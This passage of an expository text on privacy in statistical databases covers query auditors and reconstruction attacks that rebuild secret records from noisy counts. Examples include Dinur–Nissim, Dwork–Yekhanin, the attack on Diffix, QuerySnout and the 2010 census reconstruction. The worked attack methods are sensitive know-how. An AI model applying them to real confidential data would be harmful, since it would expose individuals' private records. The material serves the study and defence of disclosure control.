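Kenthapadi and colleagues solved the problem by restricting what the auditor may use to decide whether to answer. An auditor is simulatable if it uses only the earlier queries, the responses the asker has already received, and the new query. It may not use the true answer to the new query or any other data the asker has not seen.

A simulatable auditor's refusals reveal nothing about the database. As far as the asker can tell, any database that agrees with every answer so far could be the real one. The auditor decides whether to refuse using only the new query and the history of queries and answers, so it would make the same decision for all of these databases. A refusal therefore rules out none of them. The same argument applies to each later query, so the asker learns exactly as much from the whole exchange as from the answers alone.

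The name comes from the fact that the asker could run their own copy of the auditor's program and find out in advance which queries it will refuse. If the program makes random choices, the asker can still calculate the probability of a refusal. That probability is the same for every database that fits the history, so a refusal does not make any of them more or less likely.

An auditor that never refuses anything is also simulatable, so simulatability alone does not guarantee protection. The auditor can protect the data by refusing a query whenever at least one database that fits the earlier answers would give a compromising answer. The real database is one of these, so every answer the auditor releases is safe.

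In the example with five values, such an auditor always refuses max(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>4</sub>) after it has released 10 as the maximum of all five, because in some databases that fit this answer, the maximum of the four is lower than 10 and would expose *x*<sub>5</sub>. The auditor refuses whatever the real values are, so the asker learns nothing from the refusal. However, this also denies honest users a harmless answer when the maximum of the four is 10.

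A maximum could take infinitely many values, but the auditor needs to test only a limited number of them. Whether a possible answer would expose someone depends only on how it compares with the earlier answers. With *t* different earlier answers, the auditor can test just those answers, one value between each neighboring pair, one below them all and one above them all, which makes at most 2*t* + 1 cases.

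Audit Expert was simulatable, though it was built two decades before the idea existed. It decides from the rows alone, which the asker knows, and does not need the true totals. If some combination of rows isolates a record, the answers determine that record's value whatever the data are. If no combination does, then by a standard result in linear algebra that value can be changed and others adjusted so that every answered total stays the same. For example, once the New York total is out, adding any amount to student 1's score and subtracting it from student 4's leaves the total at 165. Because the values have no limits, the change can be any size, so the answers do not restrict the score at all.

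That argument fails for bounded data. The first count requested over yes/no data could be zero or equal to the number of people it covers, and either answer would reveal all their values. An auditor that must prevent disclosure for every possible database therefore has to refuse the count. It would refuse even the insurer's count of 417, which exposes nobody.

*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes an auditor that works out everything a refusal reveals, adds it to what the asker has learned from answers, and uses both to decide whether to answer the next query. It can handle sums, maxima, minima and other statistics together, but each decision requires solving optimisation problems.

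### Compromise as a change in the odds

All these auditors define compromise as learning a value exactly or within a narrow range. An all-or-nothing definition is too strict for yes/no data, since it can force the auditor to refuse every query. It is too weak for salaries and sales figures, because it doesn't count learning that a salary is almost certainly between $80,000 and $81,000 as a compromise.

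Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore proposed a probabilistic definition. They assume that the asker starts with a known probability distribution for the data. A compromise occurs if the answers make a person's value much more or much less likely to fall within some small range. The operator decides how large a change to allow.

Suppose two values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so each has a 10% chance of lying in a given ten-point range. If the asker learns that they add up to 50, each value is now equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50. The chance for each of the five lower ranges doubles to 20%, and the chance for the upper ones falls to zero. This may count as a compromise even though the asker knows neither value for certain. The total for 1,000 people usually changes the odds much less. If it differs from the expected total by a typical amount, the chance for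 the lowest or highest range moves from 10% to roughly 9.5% or 10.5%.

The auditor still cannot consult the true answer without risking a leak. Instead, it can generate many random databases that fit the earlier answers, calculate how each would answer the new query, and refuse if more than a small share of those answers would change the odds too much. Like every decision by a simulatable auditor, this one uses only information the asker already has. Kenthapadi and colleagues proved that a simulatable auditor can handle sums under this definition. The system accepts a small risk of releasing a harmful answer so that it can release useful ones. For example, the total for 1,000 people could be zero, which would reveal every value, but the probability is too small to justify a refusal.

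The protection depends on the assumed distribution. If the asker knows that one of the two people is rich, the calculated odds are wrong for that asker, and an answer that the auditor classifies as safe may reveal a lot.

*Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* applies the same precaution to a different measure of risk. Under one policy it considers, a system rejects a query if the answer would lead an attacker to assign a probability above 0.15 to the actual secret. Since that decision depends on the actual secret, a rejection gives the attacker a clue about it. The solution is to check every possible secret and reject the query if the limit would be exceeded were any of them the actual one.

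### How often auditors refuse

A safe auditor is of little use if it refuses most of the questions people want to ask. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, analysed sum queries and concluded that an auditor can answer them on a large database with few refusals. They also designed efficient auditors for maximum queries and for mixtures of maximum and minimum queries.

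The size of the database limits how many independent totals Audit Expert can release. With *n* independent totals about *n* records, an asker could solve for every value, so the auditor can release at most *n* − 1. After that, it answers only queries whose answers follow from earlier ones. A database of a million records may be very far from this limit, but the college of twelve people reaches it after eleven totals at the latest. Each new record adds an unknown and raises the limit by one.

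Present-day query systems often use simpler measures, such as noise, minimum query-set sizes, logs and limits on the number of queries. A log protects people only if someone works out what the logged answers imply together. Creţu, Cully and Houssiau (2022) built *QuerySnout*, a program that automatically searches for queries whose answers together reveal one person's secret. They assumed that an attacker could send perhaps a few hundred queries to the real system, because operators typically log queries and limit their rate. The program matched or outperformed attacks devised by experts on two real systems, Diffix and TableBuilder, which both combine noise with minimum query-set sizes.

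### One history per user or one for everybody

All the proofs so far concern a single asker. Audit Expert keeps a separate log for each user, so it has the same weakness as the insurer's separate logs. Two users who each request one of the totals can combine their answers to find student 3's score. Adam and Wortmann concluded that auditing could not feasibly account for collusion between several users, which made its value in real applications questionable. They still thought it too early to give up on the method.

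The problem also affects systems that add noise instead of refusing queries. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* examines services that retrieve documents for a language model and guarantee a limit on the information each account can extract. When *k* accounts of the same customer coordinate their queries, their joint leakage grows with the square root of *k*, so a hundred accounts can leak about ten times the limit for one account.

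Pooling all the histories closes this gap, as it did for the insurer. The auditor also needs to store only one set of rows, instead of 500 sets for 500 users. But every answer now reduces what everyone else can ask.

A single user can exhaust the database this way, by accident or on purpose. If a user can request the total salary of any two people in the table of twelve people at the college, they can ask about Adams and Baker, then Baker and Cook, and so on down the list to Knapp and Lord. These eleven queries don't reveal anyone's salary, because raising Adams's salary by some amount, lowering Baker's by the same amount, and continuing to alternate down the list leaves all eleven totals unchanged. The auditor therefore answers all eleven queries, which brings it to its ceiling.

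From then on, the database can release a total only if this alternating change would leave the total the same. That requires a group with as many people from odd-numbered places in the list as from even-numbered ones. The total for all twelve people qualifies, but the totals for the five women, the seven men, the five people in computer science and the three in statistics do not. The database will refuse these ordinary queries even from a colleague who has never used it before.

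The result is worse if Adams is the user who asked the eleven questions, because Adams knows one of the salaries and can calculate Baker's from the first total, Cook's from the second, and eventually everybody's. The auditor prevents this only if it counts Adams's salary as known from the start. For a pooled history, the operator would have to count the salary of every user who appears in the database as known, since any of them might share it with others.

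Pooling also weakens the argument that refusals reveal nothing. The proof assumes that the asker has seen the whole history, but a user of a shared auditor has seen only part of it. Someone whose first query is for the computer science total and is refused can infer that somebody else has asked a related question. With Audit Expert, this discloses nothing about the scores, because its decisions depend only on the rows. An auditor for maximum queries also uses earlier answers, so its refusals can give one user hints about answers that others received. These refusals still reveal no more than all the users could already work out together.

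A user's queries can themselves be confidential. A company might not want a competitor to find out which patients or products it is studying. In *The Privacy of the Analyst and The Power of the State*, Dwork, Naor and Vadhan made protecting each analyst's queries from other users a separate goal in a differentially private system.

Between these two extremes, an operator could keep one history for each group of users who are likely to cooperate. Chin and Özsoyoğlu proposed something similar in a broader design for secure databases, which included a component that tracks what each group has learned from queries and other sources. One group's queries would then not limit what another group could ask, but the operator would have to know which users belong together. Adam and Wortmann knew of no complete working system built on that design, and expected that running one could take considerable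 resources.

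## Rebuilding a database from noisy answers

A database that gives approximate answers doesn't have to refuse questions the way an auditor does. Denning's random samples made trackers useless, but a defense against trackers may not stop other attacks. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, asked how large the errors must be to stop every attack, however the database produces them. They proved that if the errors are too small, someone who asks enough questions can work out nearly everyone's secret. Researchers call this a reconstruction attack.

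### Secret bits and group counts

In Dinur and Nissim's model, the database holds one secret bit for each of *n* people, such as 1 if the person has an illness and 0 if not. Each query specifies a group of people, and the true answer is the number of them who are ill. The database may report any number within *E* of the true answer. It can round, add random noise, or use all the secret bits to choose the errors that will most confuse the attacker.

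The attacker knows who is in the database and how large the errors can be, and uses the answers to guess everyone's bit. If the share of wrong guesses approaches zero as *n* grows, researchers call the database blatantly non-private. Dwork, Smith and colleagues, in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, set the threshold at 90% correct. The attack has to reach that threshold for any set of bits, even random ones, so it cannot succeed just by assuming that most people are healthy.

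### Asking about every group

Suppose first that the attacker can ask about every possible group, which takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> questions. They then search all 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible lists of bits for one that agrees with every answer to within *E*. At least one such list exists, because the true list is one. If there are several, the attacker can pick any of them, since none is wrong about more than 4*E* people. The proof is short:

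1. Take the people who are ill but whom the attacker's list marks as healthy. The true count for this group equals its size, and the count according to the list is zero.
2. The attacker asked about every group, so they asked about this one. Both counts lie within *E* of the reported answer and therefore differ by at most 2*E*. So the group has at most 2*E* members.
3. Now take the people who are healthy but whom the list marks as ill. The true count is zero and the list's count equals the size of the group, so this group also has at most 2*E* members.
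4. Together, the two groups contain everyone about whom the list is wrong, which is at most 4*E* people.

The attacker doesn't need to know which groups these are. An insurer that rounds every count to the nearest multiple of five is never off by more than two, so this attacker would be wrong about at most eight employees, no matter how many the company has.

The errors therefore have to grow in proportion to *n* to keep a fixed share of the secrets safe. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* that the attacker can still get 80% of the bits right when the answers are off by up to 5% of *n*, and 90% when they are off by up to 2.5%. A database allowed errors of up to *n*/2 can answer *n*/2 to every question without consulting the data.

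A database of four people shows how the search works. Adams and Cook are ill, Baker and Dodd are healthy, and the database rounds every count to the nearest multiple of three, so *E* is 1. The attacker starts with 16 possible lists. Three of the answers are enough to eliminate all but the true one:

| Group | True count | Reported count | What the attacker can deduce | Lists left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
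| Adams, Cook | 2 | 3 | At least two are ill, so both are | 4 |
| Adams, Baker | 1 | 0 | At most one is ill, and Adams is, so Baker is healthy | 2 |
| Adams, Dodd | 1 | 0 | Dodd is healthy for the same reason | 1 |

Rounding is a poor way to use the permitted error. The database could instead report half the size of every group, which is 1 for any pair and 2 for all four people. These answers are also within 1 of the truth, but they would be the same if Baker and Dodd were the ill ones, so they don't reveal who is ill. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because 4*E* is 4 and the database has only four people. In a company of 100, the same method would hide four chosen people, but the attacker would still get the other 96 right.

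*Optimal Reconstruction from Linear Queries* (Filmus, Moran and Nesterova, 2026) works out the best possible accuracy when the secret is a list of *d* real numbers instead of bits. The attacker asks for weighted sums, with weights whose squares add up to 1, and each answer may be off by up to δ. With unlimited questions, the attacker can bring the distance between guess and truth (the square root of the summed squared errors) down to √(2*d*/(*d* + 1)) × δ. That is δ for a single number and about 1.41δ for a long list. The database can stop the attacker from doing better by reporting midpoints, much as in the example of the four people. The number of questions needed to get close to the limit grows exponentially with *d*.

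### Random groups and a linear program

Nobody can ask 2<sup>*n*</sup> questions of a database of any size. For 100 people, that number already has 31 digits. Dinur and Nissim's main result is an attack that takes far fewer questions but needs more accurate answers:

1. Choose about *n* log² *n* groups at random, flipping a coin for each person to decide whether they belong to the group. For 10,000 people, this makes roughly 1.8 million groups.
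2. Ask how many people in each group are ill.
3. Find a number between 0 and 1 for each person such that, in every group, the numbers add up to within *E* of the reported answer.
4. Round each number to 0 or 1.

Searching for whole bits in step 3 could take far too long. Allowing fractions turns the search into a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently.

To see why random groups are enough, suppose a database of 10,000 people gives answers that are off by at most 5, and consider a candidate list that is wrong about 1,000 people. A random group will include about half of them. Each ill person in the group whom the list marks as healthy lowers its count by one, and each healthy person whom it marks as ill raises it by one. If both mistakes are equally common, the gap between the list's count and the true count averages zero, with a standard deviation of √1,000/2, or about 16.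 If one mistake is more common, the gap tends to be larger. The list can fit the database's answer only if the gap is at most 10, because both counts must lie within 5 of that answer. This happens slightly less than half the time.

The candidate therefore survives 20,000 random questions with probability below 2<sup>−20,000</sup>. There are only 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible lists of bits, so the chance that at least one list with 1,000 or more mistakes survives is below 2<sup>−10,000</sup>.

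This argument covers lists of whole bits, but the linear program also allows lists of fractions, of which there are infinitely many. Rounding every fraction to the nearest multiple of 1/*n* changes no count by more than 1/2, so the proof only needs to rule out lists of these multiples. There are (*n* + 1)<sup>*n*</sup> such lists, which is why the proof uses more than a fixed multiple of *n* questions. The rounding in step 4 produces a limited number of wrong bits, because a bit comes out wrong only if its fraction was off by at least 1/2.

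In general, a list with *k* mistakes produces gaps of about √*k*/2. To rule out every list that is wrong about a fixed share of the people, the attacker needs the errors in the answers to be well below √*n*. Equivalently, Cohen and colleagues show that the number of people the attacker gets wrong is at most a constant times *E*².

Errors of √*n* are small for a large database. With a million people, √*n* is 1,000, or 0.1% of the total. Many plausible defences add smaller errors than this. In a database of 10,000 people, half of them ill, a random group of 5,000 contains about 2,500 ill people. Denning's sampling method, with 15 out of 16 records in each sample, typically gets that count wrong by about 13, well below the √*n* of 100. Errors that small would not stop someone from rebuilding the database if they could ask about enough random groups.

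### How much noise is enough

Dinur and Nissim also showed that their threshold can't be raised by more than logarithmic factors, because errors of about √*n*, apart from those factors, can protect a database from any attacker limited to a feasible amount of computation.

Suppose everyone's bit is a coin flip, and the database of 10,000 people reports half the size of every group, as in the example with four people. The true count for a group has a standard deviation of at most 50, so the chance that the answer is off by more than 300 is about two in a billion. Someone could ask a million questions and would probably get only answers accurate to within 300, yet they could have calculated every one of them without the database. An attacker who can ask about all 2<sup>*n*</sup> groups would eventually reach those for which half the size is badly wrong, such as the group of everyone who is ill.

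Such a database is no use to a researcher. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) shows that randomised response, a survey method Warner introduced in the 1960s, gives useful answers with errors of the same order. Suppose each person reports their true bit with probability 3/4 and the opposite bit otherwise. If 3,000 of 10,000 people are ill, about 2,250 of them and about 1,750 healthy people will report being ill. The analyst subtracts 2,500 from these 4,000 reports and doubles the result to get 3,000. This estimate is typically off by about 87.

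Anyone can query the list of reports as often as they like, because the noise is fixed and repeating a question doesn't average it out. An attacker can still get three-quarters of the bits right by believing every report, but if the bits are coin flips, more queries won't improve on that. A researcher may not mind errors of this size in the count, because if the 10,000 people are a random sample from a larger population, the true count of 3,000 would itself vary by about 46 from one sample to another.

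Less noise is enough when the number of questions is limited. Dinur and Nissim gave a method with errors of about √*T* for an attacker who has time for *T* steps, and so can ask at most *T* questions. To see why √*T* is enough, suppose the database adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of √*T* to every answer. One person's bit changes a count by at most 1. Even if the attacker asks for the same count all *T* times and averages the answers, the noise only falls to √*T*/√*T* = 1, which is as large as the difference they are looking for.

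For a service with 100 million users, √*n* is 10,000. The attack with random groups would take roughly 70 billion questions, and no operator would have to allow that many. If the limit is a million questions, noise of about 1,000 is enough, which is smaller than the usual sampling error. *Practical Privacy* (Blum, Dwork and colleagues, 2005) developed this approach for databases that answer far fewer questions than they have records.

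An operator can thus trade the number of questions against accuracy. Allowing four times as many questions means doubling the noise. As with limits on overlap, the operator has to count the questions of everyone who might pool answers, so Dwork, Smith and colleagues treat a group of colluding analysts as a single analyst.

Reconstruction is also easy to divide among accounts, because no question depends on an earlier answer and the attacker can choose all the groups in advance. A thousand accounts could each ask 20 of the 20,000 random questions in the example above. Each account's log would then hold only 20 noisy counts of about 5,000 people each, without the nearly identical groups that might reveal a tracker.

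A limit on questions also fails to protect the data once the operator has published a table from which people can calculate answers themselves. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding*, report that statisticians often plead for a "noisy table" that would give accurate results for analyses nobody has planned yet. Such a table can't be private if it gives very accurate answers to too many questions, because an attacker could use it to answer all the questions in a reconstruction attack.

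Once the attacker has somewhat more than *n* answers, additional ones help only a little. According to a theorem in the survey by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, an attacker who asks *m* random questions can overcome errors of up to a constant times √(*n* log(*m*/*n*)). For 10,000 people, going from 20,000 questions to a trillion raises the error that the attacker can overcome only about fivefold. An operator who can tolerate errors a little above √*n* can therefore answer a great many questions. *A Multiplicative Weights Mechanism for Privacy Preserving Data Analysis* describes later work by Blum, Ligett and Roth, who protected people's privacy while answering huge sets of counting questions known in advance.

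### A simpler attack with fixed groups

*New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms* (Dwork and Yekhanin, 2008) replaced the random groups with *n* carefully chosen ones and the linear program with simple arithmetic. The first question covers everyone, and each of the others covers half the people. The attacker chooses the halves so that, for any two people, exactly half of the *n* questions, counting the first, cover both of them or neither.

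For the four people in the earlier example, the groups are the same as before, plus the question about everyone. This time the database's errors are at most 0.3:

| Group | True count | Reported count | Reported count for the group minus the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Adams, Cook | 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Adams, Baker | 1 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Adams, Dodd | 1 | 0.9 | −0.4 |

The last column is twice the group's count minus the count for everyone. To estimate a person's bit, the attacker adds the figures for the groups that include the person, subtracts the figures for the groups that don't, and divides by *n*:

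- Adams: (2.2 + 1.4 + 0.4 − 0.4)/4 = 0.9, which rounds to 1.
- Baker: (2.2 − 1.4 + 0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.4, which rounds to 0.
- Cook: (2.2 + 1.4 − 0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.9, which rounds to 1.
- Dodd: (2.2 − 1.4 − 0.4 − 0.4)/4 = 0, which is already a bit.

In the sum for Adams, Adams's own bit appears four times with a plus sign. Each other person's bit appears twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same cancellation happens for every person and for any *n* that is a power of two. For other values of *n*, the attacker can pad the list to a power of two with imaginary healthy people.

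The errors don't accumulate either. Each figure in the last column is off by at most 3*E*, so the squares of these errors add up to at most 9*nE*². By Parseval's identity, the squared errors in the estimated bits add up to exactly 1/*n* of that sum, or at most 9*E*². An estimate rounds to the wrong bit only if it is off by at least 1/2, which adds at least 1/4 to the total. So the attacker gets the wrong bit for at most 36*E*² people. In a database of 1,048,576 people with answers that are off by up to 50, that is at most 90,000 people, or less than 9%.

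This attack has the same √*n* threshold as the one with random groups, but it always succeeds below the threshold, whereas the random-group attack has a tiny chance of failing. It is also much faster. Dwork and Yekhanin put the worst-case time for solving Dinur and Nissim's linear program on the order of *n*<sup>5</sup> log<sup>4</sup> *n*, and the time for their own calculation on the order of *n* log *n*. For a million people, *n* log *n* is about 20 million steps.

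### When some answers are badly wrong

Dinur and Nissim's linear program requires every answer to be within *E* of the truth. If even one answer is further off, the true list violates a condition, and the program may have no solution. A database could try to exploit this by answering most questions accurately and adding large errors to a few.

Dwork, McSherry and Talwar showed that this gives little protection. Their attacker asks for weighted sums of the bits, with random weights from a normal distribution. The attacker then looks for the list of bits that minimizes the sum of the distances between the answers it implies and the reported ones. This is still a linear program, but a few wild answers no longer make it unsolvable. The attack succeeds with a number of questions proportional to *n* if fewer than about 23.9% of the answers are wild and the rest are off by much less than √*n*.

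The 23.9% figure comes from the shape of the normal distribution. If the answers that aren't wild are exact, switching from the true list to a wrong one increases the misfit on each of those questions by the full difference between the answers the two lists imply. On a question with a wild answer, switching can reduce the misfit by at most that difference. The wrong list can therefore fit better only if the questions with wild answers account for at least half of the total difference. The differences follow a normal distribution, in which the largest 23.9% of values, ignoring their signs, make up half of the total.

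A database that gives more wild answers than this can make the program return any list it chooses, but only if it gives them to the right questions. If it picks those questions without regard to the attacker's weights, the attack still works when almost half of the answers are wild. If the wild answers are random and err equally often in both directions, the attack works even when nearly all answers are wild. The attack also works with weights of +1 and −1, which means comparing the counts of two groups, though it may then get a few more people wrong. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) uses this result to prove how much error a private count of distinct items must have.

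With unlimited computing time, an attacker needs only slightly more than half of the answers to be accurate. Suppose 60% are. The attacker looks for any list that fits 60% of the answers. The true list also fits 60%, so at least 20% of the answers must fit both. With random questions, two very different lists almost never overlap this much, so the attacker's list is almost certainly close to the true one. If exactly half of the answers are accurate, the database can prevent this by answering half of the questions truthfully and the other half as if everyone's bit were reversed. The attacker then can't distinguish a database in which everyone is ill from one in which nobody is.

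Dwork and Yekhanin found a fast attack that also works when just under half of the answers are wild. It determines one person's bit at a time. A question that gives Dodd a large weight and everyone else a weight of zero would reveal Dodd's bit, but its answer might be wild. The attacker therefore asks other questions, whose weights follow a random quadratic curve that passes through the question about Dodd. Each of these questions looks random on its own, so the share of wild answers among them is probably close to the overall share. Their true answers also follow a quadratic formula (in arithmetic that wraps round at a chosen prime number). The attacker finds a quadratic that fits more than half of the reported answers and uses it to calculate the answer to the question about Dodd.

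If 40% of the answers are wild, about 2,000 questions per person are enough to find the right bit at least three-quarters of the time, whatever the size of the database. Repeating the attack and taking the majority result makes it more reliable. But the other answers have to be extremely accurate, off by at most 13 when the weights go up to about 2,000. Dwork and Yekhanin call this the weakest aspect of the result, because the attack doesn't even cover a database that reverses one person's bit and then answers everything exactly.

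Someone who already knows a lot can learn more from even fewer accurate answers. Haitner, Mazor and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Complexity of Two-Party Differential Privacy* that an attacker who knows everyone's bit except one person's can find the missing bit if a share of 300ℓ/√*n* of the answers are accurate to within ℓ. This works for at least 90% of the people the missing bit could belong to. In a database of 100 million people, it is enough for 3% of the answers to be accurate to within 1. Apart from the constant, the result can't be improved, because a database that always answers zero is accurate to within ℓ on a share of random questions proportional to ℓ/√*n*.

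### What the attacks depend on

All the attacks that rebuild a whole database need many answers, mostly accurate ones, and a free choice of groups. Too few answers don't contain enough information. A count between 0 and 10,000 carries less than 14 bits, so 100 such counts carry less than 1,400 bits, even if they are exact, and can't determine 10,000 independent coin flips. But they can still expose particular people, as trackers do.

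*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) correctly points out that Dinur and Nissim assumed strictly bounded noise and that their theory does not imply that every database can be uniquely reconstructed. However, the attack of Dwork, McSherry and Talwar works without a strict bound on the noise, and an attacker doesn't need a unique solution if every database that fits the answers is close to the real one.

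Error well above √*n* stops reconstruction, but that alone doesn't guarantee privacy. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a database that picks a random half of its records once and answers every question from those, scaling up the results. If the bits are coin flips, an attacker can't expect to get more than about 75% of them right, because the answers contain no information about the records left out. But the answers may reveal everything about the half that the database picked.

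The choice of groups matters because the attacker needs questions that distinguish any two very different lists. Dwork, Smith and colleagues describe this as an exact condition. If two lists differ in many places but their answers to every permitted question are within 2*E* of each other, the database can report the midpoint each time, and no attacker can tell which list is true.

Suppose that users may ask only how many employees below a given age are ill, that no two employees are the same age, and that every second employee in order of age is ill. If the others were ill instead, the count below any age would change by at most one. An error of 1/2 in the answers is therefore enough to hide which case is real, although every employee's health status differs between the two. Histograms, which count each person in just one category, are also much easier to protect than counts of arbitrary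 groups.

But restricting users to ordinary-looking questions is often not enough. Cohen and colleagues note that counts of people who share several characteristics, such as blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August, can also allow reconstruction. *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) proves this for a broad class of statistics that combine the secret bit with a few public characteristics. For these statistics too, errors well below √*n* fail to protect the secret bits, even if a small share of the errors are larger. The proof assumes that the public characteristics are random, which real ones are not.

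Attackers also don't need to list people by name. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar suggest selecting records with hash functions, which turn the contents of each record into a random-looking number. An attacker could ask about all the records with even numbers, then use other hash functions to select other groups. The attacker might rebuild the secret bits without knowing whose they are, and later identify a person by learning enough about them to calculate their record's numbers.

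Whether reconstruction works depends on what the query language allows. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes an attack on a real query system. The main difficulty was describing random groups, because the system added more noise to questions with long descriptions.

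## Reconstruction of real data and the dispute over its importance

Diffix, the system that added more noise to longer questions, was a commercial product for querying confidential data. Its maker, Aircloak, offered rewards to anyone who could extract protected values from a test version, so Cohen and Nissim tried reconstruction on it.

Diffix adds separate random noise for each condition in a query, so the total noise grows with the square root of the number of conditions. If the noise for each condition has a standard deviation of 1, a query that selects a random 500 of 1,000 customers by listing them one by one has 500 conditions and total noise of about 22. That is too much for a reconstruction attack, which needs errors well below √1,000, or about 32. Cohen and Nissim kept the noise small by applying an arithmetic formula to the customers' ID numbers, so that a single condition on the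 result selected an effectively random group. Diffix also gives a repeated query the same noise each time, which prevents an attacker from averaging it out, but reconstruction doesn't require repeating a query. The linear program of Dwork, McSherry and Talwar then recovered the confidential values from the noisy counts.

### A program that looks for attacks

Cohen and Nissim had to study Diffix to find a way around its noise. Creţu and colleagues designed QuerySnout to find such attacks without an expert. The attacker already knows part of one person's record, for example that she is 19 and Bulgarian, and wants to know whether she has an illness. QuerySnout uses only counting queries, each of which can require the target's value for an attribute, exclude it, or ignore the attribute. With five known attributes and one secret, there are 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 possible queries.

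This small language is enough for a tracker, but noise and minimum query-set sizes make a single subtraction unreliable, so the program searches for longer lists of queries:

1. It generates many practice datasets that include the target, and decides by coin flip whether she is ill in each of them.
2. It runs a copy of the query system on every dataset and collects the answers to a candidate list of queries.
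3. It trains a classifier to work out the secret from those answers, and scores the list by the classifier's accuracy on further datasets.
4. It keeps the best lists, changes some of their queries at random, and repeats the process.

Because of the coin flips, an attacker without any answers from the system would be right half the time, so any accuracy above 50% comes from information the system leaks. The team tested the program on three real datasets, with one attacker who had only a similar dataset and another who knew everything except the target's secret. The attacks the program found for the first attacker appeared to exploit the same weakness as the experts' attacks, but more effectively.

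Operators can run the same search on their own systems before releasing them. If the search finds no attack, that wouldn't prove a system safe, because the program's query language has no arithmetic and the program therefore couldn't have produced Cohen and Nissim's formula.

### Repeated queries to an audit sample

A statistical office that wants to publish artificial records in place of real ones can check their quality against a protected sample of real records and report only averages. *AuditLock* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) simulates an analyst who can request as many of these averages as they like. The analyst knows who is in the sample but not each person's yes/no label. Each query gives everyone a random +1 or −1, the system flips the sign for people labelled "no", and the analyst receives the average.

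With 400 people in the sample, the analyst got 64% of the labels right on average after 40 queries and 84% after 200. With 360 queries, or 0.9*n*, the analyst recovered every label in half of the runs. With 400 queries, the analyst did so in every run, as expected, since 400 independent equations determine 400 unknowns.

These figures are for least squares, a method that ignores the limits on what a label can be. A linear program that uses those limits recovered every label in every run with 0.6*n* queries, or 240 for a sample of 400. Rounding the averages to the nearest 0.015 only raised this to about 280 queries. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 almost always prevented a complete recovery, as did random noise with a standard deviation of 0.015. But the rounding and noise tests counted only complete recoveries, and an attacker may be satisfied with getting most of the labels right.

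Someone who has recovered the labels can submit a model that looks them up. The model will pass the audit but be useless for anyone outside the sample. Opoku and Banahene therefore advise offices to limit the number of queries and to treat a sample as used up after about *n*/2 exact answers.

### The tables of the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau publishes its statistics, so an attacker can use them without sending any queries. After counting 308,745,538 people in 2010, the Bureau released more than 150 billion statistics, most of them about single census blocks, which can have as few as one resident. Before compiling the tables, it swapped some households between locations to create doubt about who lived where. It still considered the swapped individual records too sensitive to publish, except as a 10% sample in which no area with fewer than 100,000 people was identified. It put no such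 limits on the tables because it assumed that combining people's records into totals protected them.

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested that assumption for the Bureau. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables, which contain about 5 billion independent statistics on sex, age, race and ethnicity. The number of residents in each block with each combination of these characteristics is an unknown whole number, and every published count is the sum of some of these unknowns.

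One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. The census tables show three women aged 55 to 59, one White and two Black, and no Hispanic residents of any age, which determines the race and ethnicity of all three women. The same reasoning works for the other residents, and only one list of 16 people fits all the tables. Anyone who knows the block's only man aged 67 to 69 can therefore learn that the census file lists him as White and non-Hispanic.

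For larger blocks, the team used software that finds whole-number solutions to such equations. Two of the tables show how many men and women each block had in each of 38 age groups, so a reconstruction can be wrong only about race, ethnicity and exact age within a group.

The team then calculated how much any two lists that fit the same tables could differ. Leaving aside exact age, only one list was possible in 70% of the inhabited blocks, which were home to 97 million people, or 31% of the population. In the country as a whole, no more than 20.1% of the records could differ. An attacker can do the same calculation from public data to find out which records are certain. An earlier version of the experiment, which lacked two of the 34 tables, established only 82.9 million records with certainty, and even the later version left most of the published tables unused.

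These certainties apply to the swapped file. When Abowd and colleagues compared the rebuilt records with people's original answers, 91.9% matched on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity, and 46.6% matched when exact age was used instead of age group.

### Adding names

The rebuilt records contain no names, so to find out how many people an attacker could identify, the team used lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates that four companies had sold between 2009 and 2011. They linked each entry to a rebuilt record from the same block with the same sex and age, then checked the confidential files to see whether the link identified the right person, with the right race and ethnicity.

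Of 286.7 million usable entries, 166.1 million had a match, and 68.5 million of these matches (41%) were correct. Most of the mistakes came from the commercial lists, since only 37% of the entries agreed with the census on a person's block, sex and age group. With a perfect list, extracted from the census itself, 208.5 million of 267.8 million matches (78%) were correct.

Earlier versions of the experiment gave other figures that are still cited. For example, Georgetown CCF's *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) gives 52 million as the number of people an attacker could identify.

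### What guessing would achieve

According to *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021), Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, told a court that the results were "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming". Ruggles and Van Riper objected that the Bureau had not worked out how many matches would occur by chance. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) reports that they simulated a random reconstruction from national statistics, and that it did about as well as the Bureau's. Francis made a similar comparison with real 2010 census data, using only the kind of statistical inference a census is supposed to allow, and called it a "non-attack".

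The Bureau's final study includes two comparisons of this kind. One guesses that everybody has the most common combination of race and ethnicity in their block. The other guesses at random, in proportion to the block's residents. The table shows how they compare with the reconstruction when the attacker uses the commercial lists:

| Basis of the guess | Correct for the whole population | Share correct for unusual residents |
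|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt records | 68.5 million | 95.4% |
| Most common combination in the block | 76.3 million | 3.3% |
| Random guess in proportion | 66.3 million | 20.9% |

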